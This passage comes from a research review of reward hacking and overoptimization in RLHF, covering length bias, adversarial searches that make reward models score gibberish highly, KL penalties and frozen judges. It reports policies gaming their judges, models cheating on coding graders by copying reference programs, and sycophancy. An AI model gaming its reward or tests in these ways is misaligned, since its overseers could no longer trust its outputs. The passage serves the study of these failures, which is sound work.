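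More recent methods do better, although their results are hard to compare. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.468 between score and length, the lowest of the methods it tested but still substantial. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* rescales the rewards during training without changing the judge. The average length of its model's answers rose by only seven tokens, to 1,178, while the model's benchmark score rose from 77.2 to 92.8. Longer answers cannot explain that gain, though other features of style might.

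Lamparth and colleagues argue that suppressing one shortcut can redirect optimization to another. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model against a leading open reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, and subtracted up to 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens. At the largest penalty, answers shrank from 204 tokens to 170, as intended, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Its accuracy fell from 0.56 to 0.41 on open-ended trivia questions and did not change on multiple-choice questions. Without the length penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the change.

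They suggest that the penalty discourages hedging, which takes extra words, and that reward models favor confident answers anyway. This is a reasonable explanation for the 0.04 rise in confidence, but it explains the 15-percentage-point fall in accuracy less well, because the rise is small by comparison. The penalty may also have removed text that helped the model reach the right answer.

Testing a corrected judge on a fixed set of responses can miss such side effects. In a simple case, the features of the starting model's responses are normally distributed and the score is linear in them. Subtracting c points per token from the score then changes the average of another feature f by

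−(c/β_KL) × Cov(length, f)

where the covariance is taken over the starting model's responses. If that model's confident answers tend to be short, the covariance is negative and the penalty raises confidence. If confidence and length are unrelated, it does not. The same judge with the same correction can thus help one policy and harm another. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no measurement on a fixed set of responses can tell these outcomes apart, even if the evaluator knows the true reward of every response.

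They also retested a published correction that fits a curve of score against length and subtracts it. With answers to different prompts pooled, the average absolute correlation between score and length across five reward models fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, however, four of the five models now favored shorter answers, and three of those four had a stronger length bias than before the correction. The pooled figure was misleading because best-of-n sampling compares only answers to the same prompt. The win rate after best-of-n fell in two cases and rose in two others.

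Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published bias corrections. None came with enough reported evidence to show that it had removed one bias without strengthening another. This does not mean that the corrections failed, since 12 were reported to improve the quality of the optimized policy's output.

Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced a reward model's bias toward several features by retraining it. They added a feature such as jargon to rejected responses and trained the model to prefer the original winners. Its disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery, two features that the reward models had not overrated compared with people.

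Even a successful length correction does not end overoptimization. When Rafailov and colleagues added a length term to direct preference optimization, the win rate still rose and then fell as KL divergence grew, and the decline may have been worse than without the term. Their models could evidently exploit features other than length.

### Text found by search

Ordinary training to maximize reward exposes a reward model's errors as a side effect. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) searched for these errors deliberately with Adv-RM, a method that trains a policy to write responses that the target reward model scores highly but a second reward model scores very low.

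The researchers first tested Adv-RM in a synthetic setting like that of Gao and colleagues, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplying the gold score. An attack succeeded if the target model scored its response above another response and the gold model scored it below. Adv-RM succeeded on 99% of training prompts and 100% of new ones. It had an advantage in this comparison because the researchers generated four attacks per prompt and kept the one on which the two reward models disagreed most.

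For comparison, a policy trained in the ordinary way, but for three times the number of steps that gave the best results, succeeded on only about 8% of prompts. Many of its responses were still good, with minor quirks such as excessive formatting. Under a stricter definition of success, which required a gold score far below the starting model's usual range, the overtrained policy succeeded less than 3% of the time and Adv-RM at least 93%.

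Adv-RM also worked against three leading reward models when people judged the results. It succeeded in 100% of cases against a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model, 83% against a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model and 79% against a 340-billion-parameter Nemotron model. Ordinary overoptimization succeeded in 18% to 24%. Each figure is based on about 50 examples. The reward models made different errors. The Skywork model rewarded responses that merely repeated the prompt, the smaller Nemotron model accepted gibberish in the middle of a long text, and the larger one gave high scores to text without punctuation.

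Adv-RM's policy writes ordinary language, so its responses are mostly readable. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained policies to raise a judge's score with text that need not be language. They used two versions of the search and no KL penalty. The table gives average scores on 100 prompts for two Skywork judges, one built on Llama and the other on Qwen. The two judges' scales are not comparable.

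| Text scored | Llama-based judge | Qwen-based judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | 17.5 | 8.1 |
| Random tokens | −3.4 | −7.9 |
| Gibberish, first version of the search | 33.6 | 16.9 |
| Gibberish, second version of the search | 43.8 | 14.8 |

The second version's 800 responses consisted of repeated fragments, words from several languages and pieces of computer code, yet with the Llama-based judge they all scored higher than GPT-5's answers to the same prompts. When asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, the policy produced a string of programming terms that scored 43.75, while GPT-5's story scored 30.63.

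The low scores for random tokens show that the judge does not reward nonsense in general. It was not simply rewarding length either. When Zhang and colleagues cut responses from the first version short, the average score stayed below GPT-5's at every length up to 1,792 tokens, then rose from about 7 to more than 30 at the full 2,048. The random-token scores also show that high-scoring gibberish is very rare among all possible strings, so random sampling is a poor way to find it. This makes it less reassuring that, in Kwa and colleagues' test, most of the scores that reward models gave to random sequences looked roughly normal.

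Lamparth and colleagues used the same Llama-based judge from Skywork. They trained a policy against it for 600 steps with a small KL penalty, and the policy's accuracy did not fall when there was no length penalty. A judge can evidently have extreme errors that an ordinary training run never reaches.

### Would a reader be misled?

Readers can recognize the gibberish. Adv-RM's responses are less extreme, but people still preferred the alternative response in most cases. Another language model was a less reliable check than people. Human evaluators found that 83% of the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron judge succeeded, compared with only 24% when a 405-billion-parameter Llama model was the evaluator. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the attacks may have fooled the Llama model as well.

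Shortcut features give mixed results on this test. People mostly agreed with the reward models about lists, and they chose flattering responses about half the time. But when they compared two versions of the same response, jargon and vagueness misled people much less than they misled the reward models. The comparison may have made these features unusually easy to notice. People rating two unrelated answers on a difficult subject have more to weigh, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* suggests they may treat length as a sign of thoroughness.

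A response that exploits shortcut features still looks like a reasonable answer. A reader might notice the padding or flattery and dislike it, but would have to think about whether it made the answer worse. The survey makes a similar distinction, classing verbosity, flattery and formatting tricks as exploitation of features, and the search for a judge's blind spots as exploitation of the evaluator.

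### Would another judge make the same mistake?

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, ran the most direct test of whether errors carry over from one reward model to another. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed within each size. They then trained five reward models from each language model for each of three tasks, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size and task. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, giving helpful replies, and writing summaries that are faithful to a news article.

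Judges of the same size were about equally accurate on ordinary test pairs, but they disagreed more about the responses that optimization selected. When one judge picked the best of n responses, judges from the same pretraining run also gave its choice high scores, but judges from other runs scored it significantly lower. On the Reddit and helpfulness tasks, two judges from different pretraining runs picked different winners from the same 16 responses more than half the time. During reinforcement learning on the Reddit task, agreement between judges fell further, particularly when the KL penalty was weak. Many of the errors that a policy exploits are therefore specific to one judge or one pretraining run.

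Averaging the scores of several judges should reduce errors that only some of them make, but not a bias they all share. If one judge in five overrates a response by 5 points, the average score is only 1 point too high. If all five overrate lists by 1 point, the average is also 1 point too high, and adding more judges with the same preference does not help.

Eisenstein and colleagues compared single reward models with ensembles, using a still larger reward model to score the results. With best-of-n on the Reddit task, summaries chosen by a single large reward model scored higher than the starting model's summaries in 85.3% of comparisons. This rose to 87.3% with five reward models that shared a pretraining run, and to 90% with five that were pretrained separately. In reinforcement learning, the larger model's score sometimes fell as the training reward rose, most often with single reward models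 and least often with separately pretrained ensembles.

Yet the ensembles did not prevent the most visible changes in style. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses contained lists. After reinforcement learning, the share was roughly 50% with three of the five individual reward models and with the ensemble. On the Reddit task, training against the ensemble doubled the length of summaries and the amount of text copied from the post. On the faithfulness task, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, because a summary with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles can measure uncertainty well near their training examples but underestimate it far from them, where every member may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

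The five judges shared an architecture, a source of pretraining text and a set of preference labels, so any of these could have caused the errors they had in common. Bharadwaj and colleagues' results suggest that some errors are not limited to these judges, since commercial evaluators from three companies also differed from people in how they judged length and vagueness.

Adversarial inputs, by contrast, appear to transfer poorly between reward models, though the evidence is weaker. Bukharin and colleagues found some weak transfer of attacks involving the Skywork model and none between the two Nemotron models. This is partly because their method searches for responses that a second judge scores low. When the target was the Skywork model or the larger Nemotron model, the second judge was the smaller Nemotron model, so those attacks were bound to transfer badly to it. The search for attacks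 on the smaller Nemotron model used a different second judge, so their failure to transfer to the larger Nemotron model is more informative.

Adv-RM could not have found an error that both of its judges shared, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge. Zhang and colleagues' search could have, because it used only the target's score, but they did not report whether gibberish that fooled one judge also fooled another. Their attacks worked on both judges after separate searches, so both have errors of this kind, which may or may not be the same errors.

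### Retraining on adversarial inputs

If correcting a reward model's scores on adversarial inputs makes ordinary training safer, that would suggest adversarial inputs are related to ordinary overoptimization. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 pairs to the preference data, each with a good ordinary response as the winner and an adversarial one as the loser. They trained a new reward model on the enlarged data, attacked it, and repeated the process. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked.

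Ordinary training against the corrected judge kept improving the policy for two to three times as many steps as before. In the synthetic setting, the peak gold score rose only a little, so the main benefit was a smaller decline after the peak. Responses also showed little of the usual growth in length, although Adv-RM does not target length. The two kinds of error therefore seem connected, at least in how a judge scores unfamiliar text.

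Teaching the judge to reject responses taken from other prompts was also a strong defense, although training against Adv-RM's judge was more stable. Both methods expose the judge to bad text unlike its usual examples, and this may matter more than the particular errors. Adv-RM's examples were not very diverse, and adding many more than 1,000 made the final policy worse. The procedure took 672 GPU-hours, three times as much as standard training. Adv-RM has not been shown to work against the kind of gibberish that Zhang and colleagues found. They propose adversarial training on their own examples as future work.

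### Which kind of error fooled the discriminators

Most of the text that fooled discriminators had features that look like shortcuts. One of Scialom and colleagues' discriminators mistook very predictable summaries for human writing, and those summaries could easily have fooled a reader too. The discriminator trained to reject random words made the same mistake, but the two that had seen such summaries in training did not.

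A less noticed result from the same experiment looks more like an adversarial input, although finding it took no search. The discriminator whose machine-written training examples were all very predictable scored random words above human summaries. No reader would make that mistake, and the other three discriminators did not make it either. This discriminator had learned that machine text is predictable, so it scored the least predictable text as the most human. Relying on a shortcut feature can therefore lead a discriminator to favor obviously bad text, so shortcut biases and adversarial errors are not always separate.

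The discriminators' shortcuts in this experiment depended on the generator's samples, whereas reward models trained on people's choices tend to favor the same features, such as length and lists, whichever policy they later score. Two discriminators might share an error only if they had trained against similar generators. Scialom and colleagues' discriminators had different training data, so comparing them is not equivalent to the test by Eisenstein and colleagues, which varied only the random seed.

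The evidence from Chi and colleagues is weaker. Their student's very long responses look like the length bias seen in reward models, but they could also be overshoot against a discriminator whose scores were correct. Scores from a second discriminator would help to distinguish the two.

Premise 4 is therefore plausible for shortcut features, though the particular features may differ. It is untested for adversarial inputs, because none of these studies trained a generator to search for nonsense that a text discriminator would accept. Discriminators probably do accept some nonsense, since they are classifiers and researchers have long been able to fool text classifiers. But one standard attack, which replaces words with synonyms, never succeeded against Bukharin and colleagues' reward model under their stricter definition of success, so an attack's success against one kind of model is a poor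 guide to its success against another.

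## Whether limited optimization pressure is what prevents exploitation

Training against a learned judge often produces a better policy, even though almost every learned judge has errors. According to premise 5, this is possible only because developers keep the policy from reaching those errors, either by stopping the run early or by penalizing the policy for moving away from its starting point. A developer can test whether these limits are the only reason by holding the optimization pressure fixed and changing the starting policy or the judge to see whether that prevents exploitation, or by removing the limits to see whether exploitation follows. Both tests require knowing when two runs are under equal pressure.

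### Equal KL divergence, unequal pressure

Lambert estimates that reinforcement learning used about ten times as much KL divergence as best-of-n in the 2022 scaling experiments. Best-of-n always samples from the starting policy, so doubling n adds less than 0.7 nats. Reinforcement learning starts each step from the policy that the last step produced. Gao and colleagues found that, without a penalty, its KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

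Two reinforcement learning runs can also differ in quality at the same KL divergence. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts, with a larger reward model supplying the gold score. Some runs used reference resets, which periodically replace the reference in the KL penalty with the current policy. In theory, four rounds at a penalty weight of β_KL = 0.2 have the same optimum as one run at β_KL = 0.05. However, a 1-billion-parameter model with resets reached higher gold scores than it did with any fixed penalty weight, even at similar KL divergence. Its win rate against the reference summaries was 78.1%, compared with 62.2% for the best fixed penalty. Resets also improved two of the three other models tested and left the third about the same.

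Resetting the reference too often can do harm. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, warn that in image generation, a reference that follows the policy too closely lets the policy drift and can amplify reward hacking. They added a second penalty tied to the original model. Ackermann and colleagues' resets may have helped because they came only after the reward had leveled off, by which time the judge had become more accurate on the policy's current text.

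The number of samples, n, is no better as a common scale. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, consider a judge whose scores are normally distributed among correct answers and also among incorrect ones. Suppose correct answers score higher on average but incorrect answers vary more. The winner is then more likely to be correct at small n, but at very large n it is almost always incorrect, because the most extreme scores come from the more variable group. The top scores of the two groups draw level at roughly

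n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)]

where μ_c and σ_c are the mean and standard deviation for correct answers, and μ_w and σ_w are those for incorrect ones. If correct answers score 1 point higher on average and have a standard deviation of 1, then n* is about 3,000 when the incorrect answers' standard deviation is 1.25, and about 7 when it is 1.5. The formula is only a rough guide, especially at small n. Still, drawing 100 samples could be mild pressure on one judge and far too much for another.

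### A rare exploit

Suppose ordinary responses to a prompt all score about 0, with differences just large enough to break ties, and one exploit scores 10. The starting policy produces the exploit with probability e^−20, or about once in 485 million responses. The optimal policy under a KL penalty multiplies each starting probability by exp(score/β_KL), so the exploit's probability relative to all other responses combined is e^(−20 + 10/β_KL).

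| β_KL | Exploit's weight relative to the rest | Exploit's share of output | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e^−10 | 0.005% | 0.0004 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 50% | 9.3 |
| 0.4 | e^5 | 99.3% | 19.8 |

Protection against the exploit depends as much on the starting model's probabilities as on the penalty. The exploit reaches half of all output when β_KL equals its score divided by the negative logarithm of its starting probability, here 10/20, or 0.5. If the starting policy wrote it with probability e^−10 instead, about once in 22,000 responses, this threshold would rise to 1, and a β_KL between 0.5 and 1 would no longer keep the exploit below half of all output.

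Best-of-n would need about 485 million samples to draw the exploit once on average. The optimal policy at β_KL = 0.5 produces the exploit half the time. Best-of-30,000 has the same KL divergence, 9.3 nats, but returns the exploit for only one prompt in 16,000.

Training may never reach the optimum in the table, because the policy gradient reinforces only responses that the policy has sampled. If the policy does not drift toward this exploit, a run of 1,000 steps with 512 responses per step has about a 0.1% chance of sampling it.

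Drift can make reinforcement learning much more dangerous than that figure suggests. Suppose the exploit combines four independent traits, each with a starting probability of e^−5 and worth 2.5 points. The starting policy still writes all four together with probability e^−20. But a batch of 512 responses contains three or four examples of each trait on average, so training can reinforce the traits separately until the combination is common. Rarity therefore protects well against an exploit that earns nothing until it is complete, but poorly against one that earns reward gradually, such as length. Zhang and colleagues' policies learned to write high-scoring gibberish without a KL penalty, so some gibberish presumably earns reward gradually too.

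A short optimization run may also be a poor guide to a longer one, because stronger pressure can change which responses have the most influence. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), weak pressure makes a trait such as agreeing with the user more or less common depending on the average score of the responses that have it. Under strong pressure, a few rare responses with extreme scores can outweigh that average and reverse the change.

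The choice of penalty also matters. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) cites an argument that a KL penalty can be too weak to prevent reward hacking and that a penalty on chi-squared divergence is safer. Under a KL penalty, a response's probability grows exponentially with its score, but under a chi-squared penalty it grows only linearly. In the example, a chi-squared penalty with weight 0.5 makes the exploit 11 times as likely as at the start, or one response in 44 million. This weight is not on the same scale as the KL weight, but it would have to fall to about 0.00000002 before the exploit made up half the output. However, cautious selection passes over good responses when the judge's high scores are reliable, so *Best-of-Tails* adjusts the amount of caution for each prompt.

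### How soon best-of-n meets a judge's errors

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) show in *Whether or Where?* that best-of-n depends almost entirely on the quality of the top 1/n of responses by score. At n = 64, almost half of the winners come from the top 1%. If the judge's errors affect only the top fraction δ of responses, they change the winner's average quality by at most nδ times the range of possible quality. An error confined to the top millionth therefore changes the average quality of the best-of-1,000 winner by at most 0.1% of that range.

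Gui and colleagues tested how often real reward models fail among the responses they score highest, using public data with 32 responses per prompt, 13 reward models and five tasks. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top-scoring eighth of responses showed no sign of being worse than average. All six exceptions involved writing code. With one of these reward models, accuracy under best-of-n sampling peaked at n = 2. With three others, accuracy was already lower at n = 2 and had fallen by 8 to 17 percentage points at n = 32. Best-of-2 has a KL divergence of only 0.19 nats, so limiting optimization pressure could not have made those three reward models useful.

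Another test had a judge choose among answers to 500 math problems, with 256 answers available for each. Accuracy was highest when the judge chose from n = 64 answers, with no statistically clear decline by n = 256. When the judge saw the answers without the questions, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and fell 6 points by n = 256. Both tests used the same answers and values of n, so the difference came from the judge's scores. Removing the question also changed the format of the judge's input, which may have caused some of the decline.

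A value of n that is safe in one experiment may not be safe in another. Gui and colleagues saw no clear decline up to n = 256 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with any of four judges. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that accuracy on the same benchmark rose and then fell as n grew. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the turning point the "hacking threshold" and treats it as something to tune for each method, which in best-of-n means adjusting n.

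### The KL penalty and policy size in the 2022 experiments

Gao and colleagues tested the KL penalty using a policy and a reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. Changing the penalty's weight did not change the gold score at a given KL divergence. The penalty only made the policy settle at an earlier point on the same curve, so its effect on the gold score was "akin to early stopping". It did raise the proxy score at a given KL divergence, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores, so they set the penalty to zero in all their other reinforcement learning runs.

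Those runs were still partly restrained, because their reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), discourages each update from moving far from a recent version of the policy. This indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty, and Gao and colleagues did not know why.

These results partly support premise 5, because a run that stops before the gold score peaks avoids the decline. But they don't show that the KL penalty is especially good at keeping a policy away from the judge's errors. Gao and colleagues also cautioned that the result could be sensitive to training settings. Ackermann and colleagues' gains from reference resets show that changing the penalty can improve quality at a given KL divergence.

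The larger of the two policies in these experiments peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller one, even though a more capable policy might find the judge's errors sooner. It also moved less from its starting point in the same number of steps. Gao and colleagues suggest an explanation based on the Bayesian reading of the KL penalty, which treats the starting policy as the prior. A larger model may be a better prior, because it predicts human demonstrations more accurately, without applying more optimization pressure to the judge. If so, a larger policy does not need a tighter limit, though two sizes are little evidence for this.

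### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa and colleagues proved that a KL penalty can fail even when the policy stays arbitrarily close to its starting point. Their result assumes that the judge's scores for the starting policy's responses are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a score above x shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive t. Power laws meet this condition, but normal and exponential distributions do not.

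Under this assumption, for any target score and any KL budget above zero, some policy has an average score above the target while staying within the budget. The policy in the proof makes scores above a high threshold more likely and all others slightly less likely. Suppose a score above 1,000 has a starting probability of one in a billion, as under a power law with exponent 3. Raising that probability to one in 1,000 adds at least about 1 point to the average score and uses only 0.013 nats of the KL budget. With a threshold of one million, adding 1 point requires a probability of only one in a million and uses less than 0.00003 nats.

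With an exponential tail, the starting probability of a score above 1,000 is e^−1000. Raising that probability to one in 1,000 requires about 1 nat of KL divergence, and a higher threshold does not reduce the divergence needed for the same gain in average score.

The heavy-tailed policy raises the judge's average score enormously, but it changes so few responses that average quality hardly moves, provided quality is light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. The theorem does not require the judge's errors to be independent of quality. It also applies to language models, because a response's score depends only on the finished text.

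The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the KL divergence would both grow. The problem cannot arise if the judge's scores are bounded, and real scores can be heavy-tailed only over some range because there are only finitely many texts of limited length. Training also cannot reinforce the extreme responses unless the model produces them during training. The policy in the example depends on responses that the starting model writes once in a billion attempts, so their rarity could still prevent exploitation even when the penalty has no effect.

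Real reward models do not clearly meet the assumption. Most of the score distributions that Kwa and colleagues sampled looked light-tailed. Because sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, they also ran an automated search for text that scored highly under Starling, a 7-billion-parameter reward model. The best text it found was 133 tokens long and had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the chat model used as the starting policy, which is a geometric mean of about 1 in 24,000 per token. A policy that wrote this text 1% of the time would diverge from the starting policy by 13.35 nats and raise the average score by only 0.026. With the same divergence, best-of-n could choose the best of about 1.7 million responses.

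*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) likewise describes common open reward models as approximately light-tailed on familiar prompts, so its experiments add heavy tails artificially to test the theory. Simulations by Gui and colleagues show why such checks are inconclusive. They gave a judge errors from several heavy-tailed distributions. With the heaviest tails, quality was clearly falling by n = 512. With the least heavy, it was still rising at that point, although in theory it must eventually fall.

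Light-tailed errors do not guarantee safety either. Gui and colleagues prove that if a judge's errors are normally distributed but largest on low-quality responses, best-of-n can do worse than random selection. In one simulation it did so by n = 512. El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe a similar case in which optimization lowers quality without limit because the errors have the thickest tail where quality is lowest.

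Kwa and colleagues conclude that the success of training with imperfect reward models "cannot be explained solely by the KL regularization". Their theorem only weakly supports this, because they found little sign of the heavy tails it assumes. The better argument is that real errors appear to depend on quality, in which case a KL penalty may not prevent harm even with light tails. Their conclusion is also narrower than a denial of premise 5, because it concerns only the KL penalty. A run can also be safe because it is short or because the optimizer never samples the exploit.

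### Runs without the usual limits

Many developers have stopped using a KL penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites large training runs that improved reasoning without one. The clearest successes used rule-based rewards, which check, for example, whether the final answer to a math problem matches the known answer. The paper also points out that a KL limit only restricts the policies over which training maximizes the reward, and does not correct flaws in the reward itself.

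Ackermann and colleagues compared a rule-based reward with a learned judge by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K problems. Either a rule or a language model judge checked the answers. The judge also had only 1.5 billion parameters, but it was given the correct answer. The table gives the trained model's accuracy on test problems.

| Training | Rule-based reward | Language model as judge |
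|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| No regularization | 72.9% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 72.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 75.7% | 67.8% |

Whether a run needs a limit on optimization depends heavily on the judge. Removing the KL penalty made almost no difference to the model trained against the rule but ruined the one trained against the learned judge. In similar runs with a smaller policy, the learned judge's score rose sharply while accuracy fell, and the policy filled its answers with brackets and invented HTML tags.

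Gradient regularization, the most successful method in the table, does not directly limit how far the policy moves from its starting point. It penalizes the size of the policy gradient, which steers training toward policies whose score would change little if their parameters changed slightly. The reasoning is that similar responses should be similar in quality, so a judge that gives them very different scores is probably wrong about at least one. Avoiding sharp peaks in the score should therefore avoid some of the judge's errors. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the method could fail on errors without sharp peaks. A general preference for longer answers may be an error of this kind.

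Premise 5 is informative only if "pressure" means how far or how hard the run optimizes, regardless of direction. A defender could broaden the term to count gradient regularization as another form of restraint, since it too keeps the policy from collecting some of the available reward. But if "limited pressure" includes every change to training that steers the policy away from errors, the premise becomes true by definition.

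Other long runs against learned judges have failed too. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) trained models for clinical counseling and creative writing. When a preference reward model provided the only reward, patterns it rewarded spread to most responses and even to the policy's reasoning, which it did not score. Adding penalties for such patterns as they appeared allowed longer training and gave better responses. This is direct evidence that limited optimization pressure is not the only thing that prevents exploitation, because changing the reward allowed more optimization.

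The failure can also come quickly. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter policy trained only on the scores of a process reward model, which rates each step of a solution. Around iteration 30, the policy's KL divergence jumped and it began giving empty or extremely short answers. Some long runs don't end this way. Bukharin and colleagues' overtrained policy still wrote many good responses, and Lamparth and colleagues' policy kept its accuracy with only a small KL penalty.

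### The starting policy

The cleanest test of the starting policy comes from on-policy distillation, in which a small student model writes responses and a larger, fixed teacher model scores each token by the probability it assigns to that token. In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student on math problems with a 4-billion-parameter teacher. After training, 99.4% of the student's responses ran to the length limit and 38% contained severe repetition, up from about 4% each before training. The teacher's rates were 2.1% and zero.

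The untrained student's highest-scoring responses were unusually long and repetitive. The teacher rarely wrote such text itself but scored it highly when the student did, and training made it common in the student's responses.

Cui and colleagues then repeated the training with the same teacher, data and optimization settings, but started from a student that had first learned from example solutions. This student rarely wrote the long, repetitive responses, and it never collapsed. Its final accuracy across four math tests was 16.4%, compared with 10.2% for the student that collapsed, partly because it had a better starting point. The collapsed student's accuracy had also risen, from 1.4%, even though its text degenerated. But the comparison shows that changing the starting policy can prevent degeneration without reducing optimization pressure.

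Fine-tuning can also make a starting policy more vulnerable. *Countdown-Code* (2026) took several models that had resisted exploiting a flawed reward and fine-tuned them on data that included examples of cheating. During reinforcement learning, the models then learned to exploit the reward within 100 steps, and two Qwen models ended up cheating more than 96% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B had the same fine-tuning but almost never cheated. General ability does not seem to explain this difference, since the Llama and Qwen models were similar in size.

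The policy's ability does matter when a task is too hard for it. *Kevin* (2025) describes training models to write fast programs for graphics processors, using an automatic grader instead of a learned judge. An early 7-billion-parameter model often cheated by copying the reference program it was supposed to improve on. When a model cannot write a correct program, cheating may be its only way to earn a reward, so training reinforces cheating strongly. The developers switched to a more capable 32-billion-parameter model, but some cheating remained until they made the grader stricter.

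The generators in early language GANs started out much worse than today's policies, and their rewards were weak and noisy. Limited optimization pressure may therefore explain why those experiments found so little exploitation, but the pressure was limited because training worked badly. Today's policies start with fluent text that a judge can rank, and reinforcement learning reliably raises their scores. Something other than limited pressure must therefore prevent exploitation, and part of it is the low probability that these policies give to nonsense.

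The harm from a discriminator's error can depend heavily on how likely the generator is to write the text that triggers it. Scialom and colleagues' discriminator, for example, scored random words above human summaries. A generator with random parameters would write something like random words in its first batch and could get that high score immediately. A pretrained model would almost never write them, so the same error would be harmless for much longer.

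### The judge and its data

Pretraining should also help the judge, because a network that already represents the meaning of text has less to learn from a limited set of comparisons. None of these experiments compares a pretrained judge with an untrained one under equal optimization pressure, so how much it helps is unknown. Pretraining alone does not prevent exploitation, since the judge that rewarded brackets and HTML tags was a pretrained language model.

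There is better evidence that the reward model's capacity limits exploitation. Larger reward models allowed larger gains in the 2022 experiments, and *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) found that a judge's capacity mattered more than whether it came from the same model family as the policy. Policies learned to supply whatever their judge rewarded but could not check. They invented specific details under one judge and deflected the question under another. Sycophancy, which the judges failed to detect but did not reward, persisted without growing. More optimization pressure thus amplifies the errors that a judge rewards, and a judge that can check more claims rewards fewer errors.

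More preference data also makes more optimization worthwhile, but it does not remove the need to limit it. Aouad and colleagues estimate that the useful KL budget grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

Premise 5 is false as worded. The starting policy and the judge both prevent exploitation at pressures that would otherwise cause it, and optimizing against some judges is harmful at almost any pressure. The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that sustained optimization against a learned judge often leads to exploitation when there is no other safeguard.

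### Stopping a run by human evaluation

Developers who don't know the right KL budget can still limit optimization pressure by checking the policy during training and keeping the best version. This requires a measure of quality other than the judge's score. Human evaluation is the obvious choice, but it is slow and covers few responses.

In another experiment by Ackermann and colleagues, the size of the gain depended on the optimization method even though every run was stopped early. They trained models to follow instructions and stopped each run according to its win rate during training, as judged by a language model. A 3-billion-parameter model started with a win rate of 26.3% and reached 44.2% without regularization, 52.8% with a KL penalty and 59.2% with gradient regularization. The language model used to choose the stopping points had also supplied the preference data, so people might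 have stopped the runs at different points.

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows how human checks can fail. OpenAI released it despite expert testers' doubts, and Lambert notes that no evaluation used in the release decision measured sycophancy.

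## Frozen judges compared with judges that keep learning

Premise 6 is that a judge is exploitable because it stays fixed while the policy changes. A clean test would train the same policy twice, with the same optimizer and the same number of labels, and update the judge in only one of the runs. In most experiments, the updated judge also had more data, a different kind of label or a different training schedule, any of which could explain part of the result.

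### Early evidence from games

One of the oldest tests, a Pong experiment by Christiano and colleagues, is also one of the cleaner ones. When the reward model learned only from early comparisons, the agent sometimes failed to learn to score. That reward model had about as many comparisons as the one that kept receiving new ones, roughly 5,500, and in both cases a program that knew the true score supplied the labels. The main difference was when the comparisons were made. An untrained agent plays almost at random, so its clips probably contained many lost points and few won ones. Christiano and colleagues concluded that such a reward model captures only part of the true reward, because the agent later reaches situations that the early clips did not cover.

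For each of nine Atari games, Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from their most successful run, in which it had learned alongside an agent, then froze it and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The new agent had an advantage because its reward model had already learned from all 6,800 comparisons when the agent's training began. But it did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained with a reward model that was still learning. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse, and the predicted reward rose steeply as the game score collapsed.

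A likely reason is that the labels had corrected the reward model only in situations the first agent reached. A new agent explores differently and can find loopholes no one has labeled. When labeling continues during training, once the agent uses an exploit often, the annotator sees it and can mark it as worse. Ibarz and colleagues still saw temporary exploitation in such runs, with the score dropping while the predicted reward rose, especially when labels were noisy. They found persistent exploitation only with frozen reward models.

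In the other six games, freezing the reward model did no comparable damage over 50 million steps. So agents do not always exploit a frozen judge, even one that was never trained on their behavior.

### A text discriminator, frozen and co-trained

The most direct comparison on text comes from Chi and colleagues at Microsoft, whose students learned from GPT-5-Chat's responses to about 200,000 chatbot prompts. In both of the runs they compared, the student first spent one epoch learning to reproduce the teacher's responses. The runs then used the discriminator differently:

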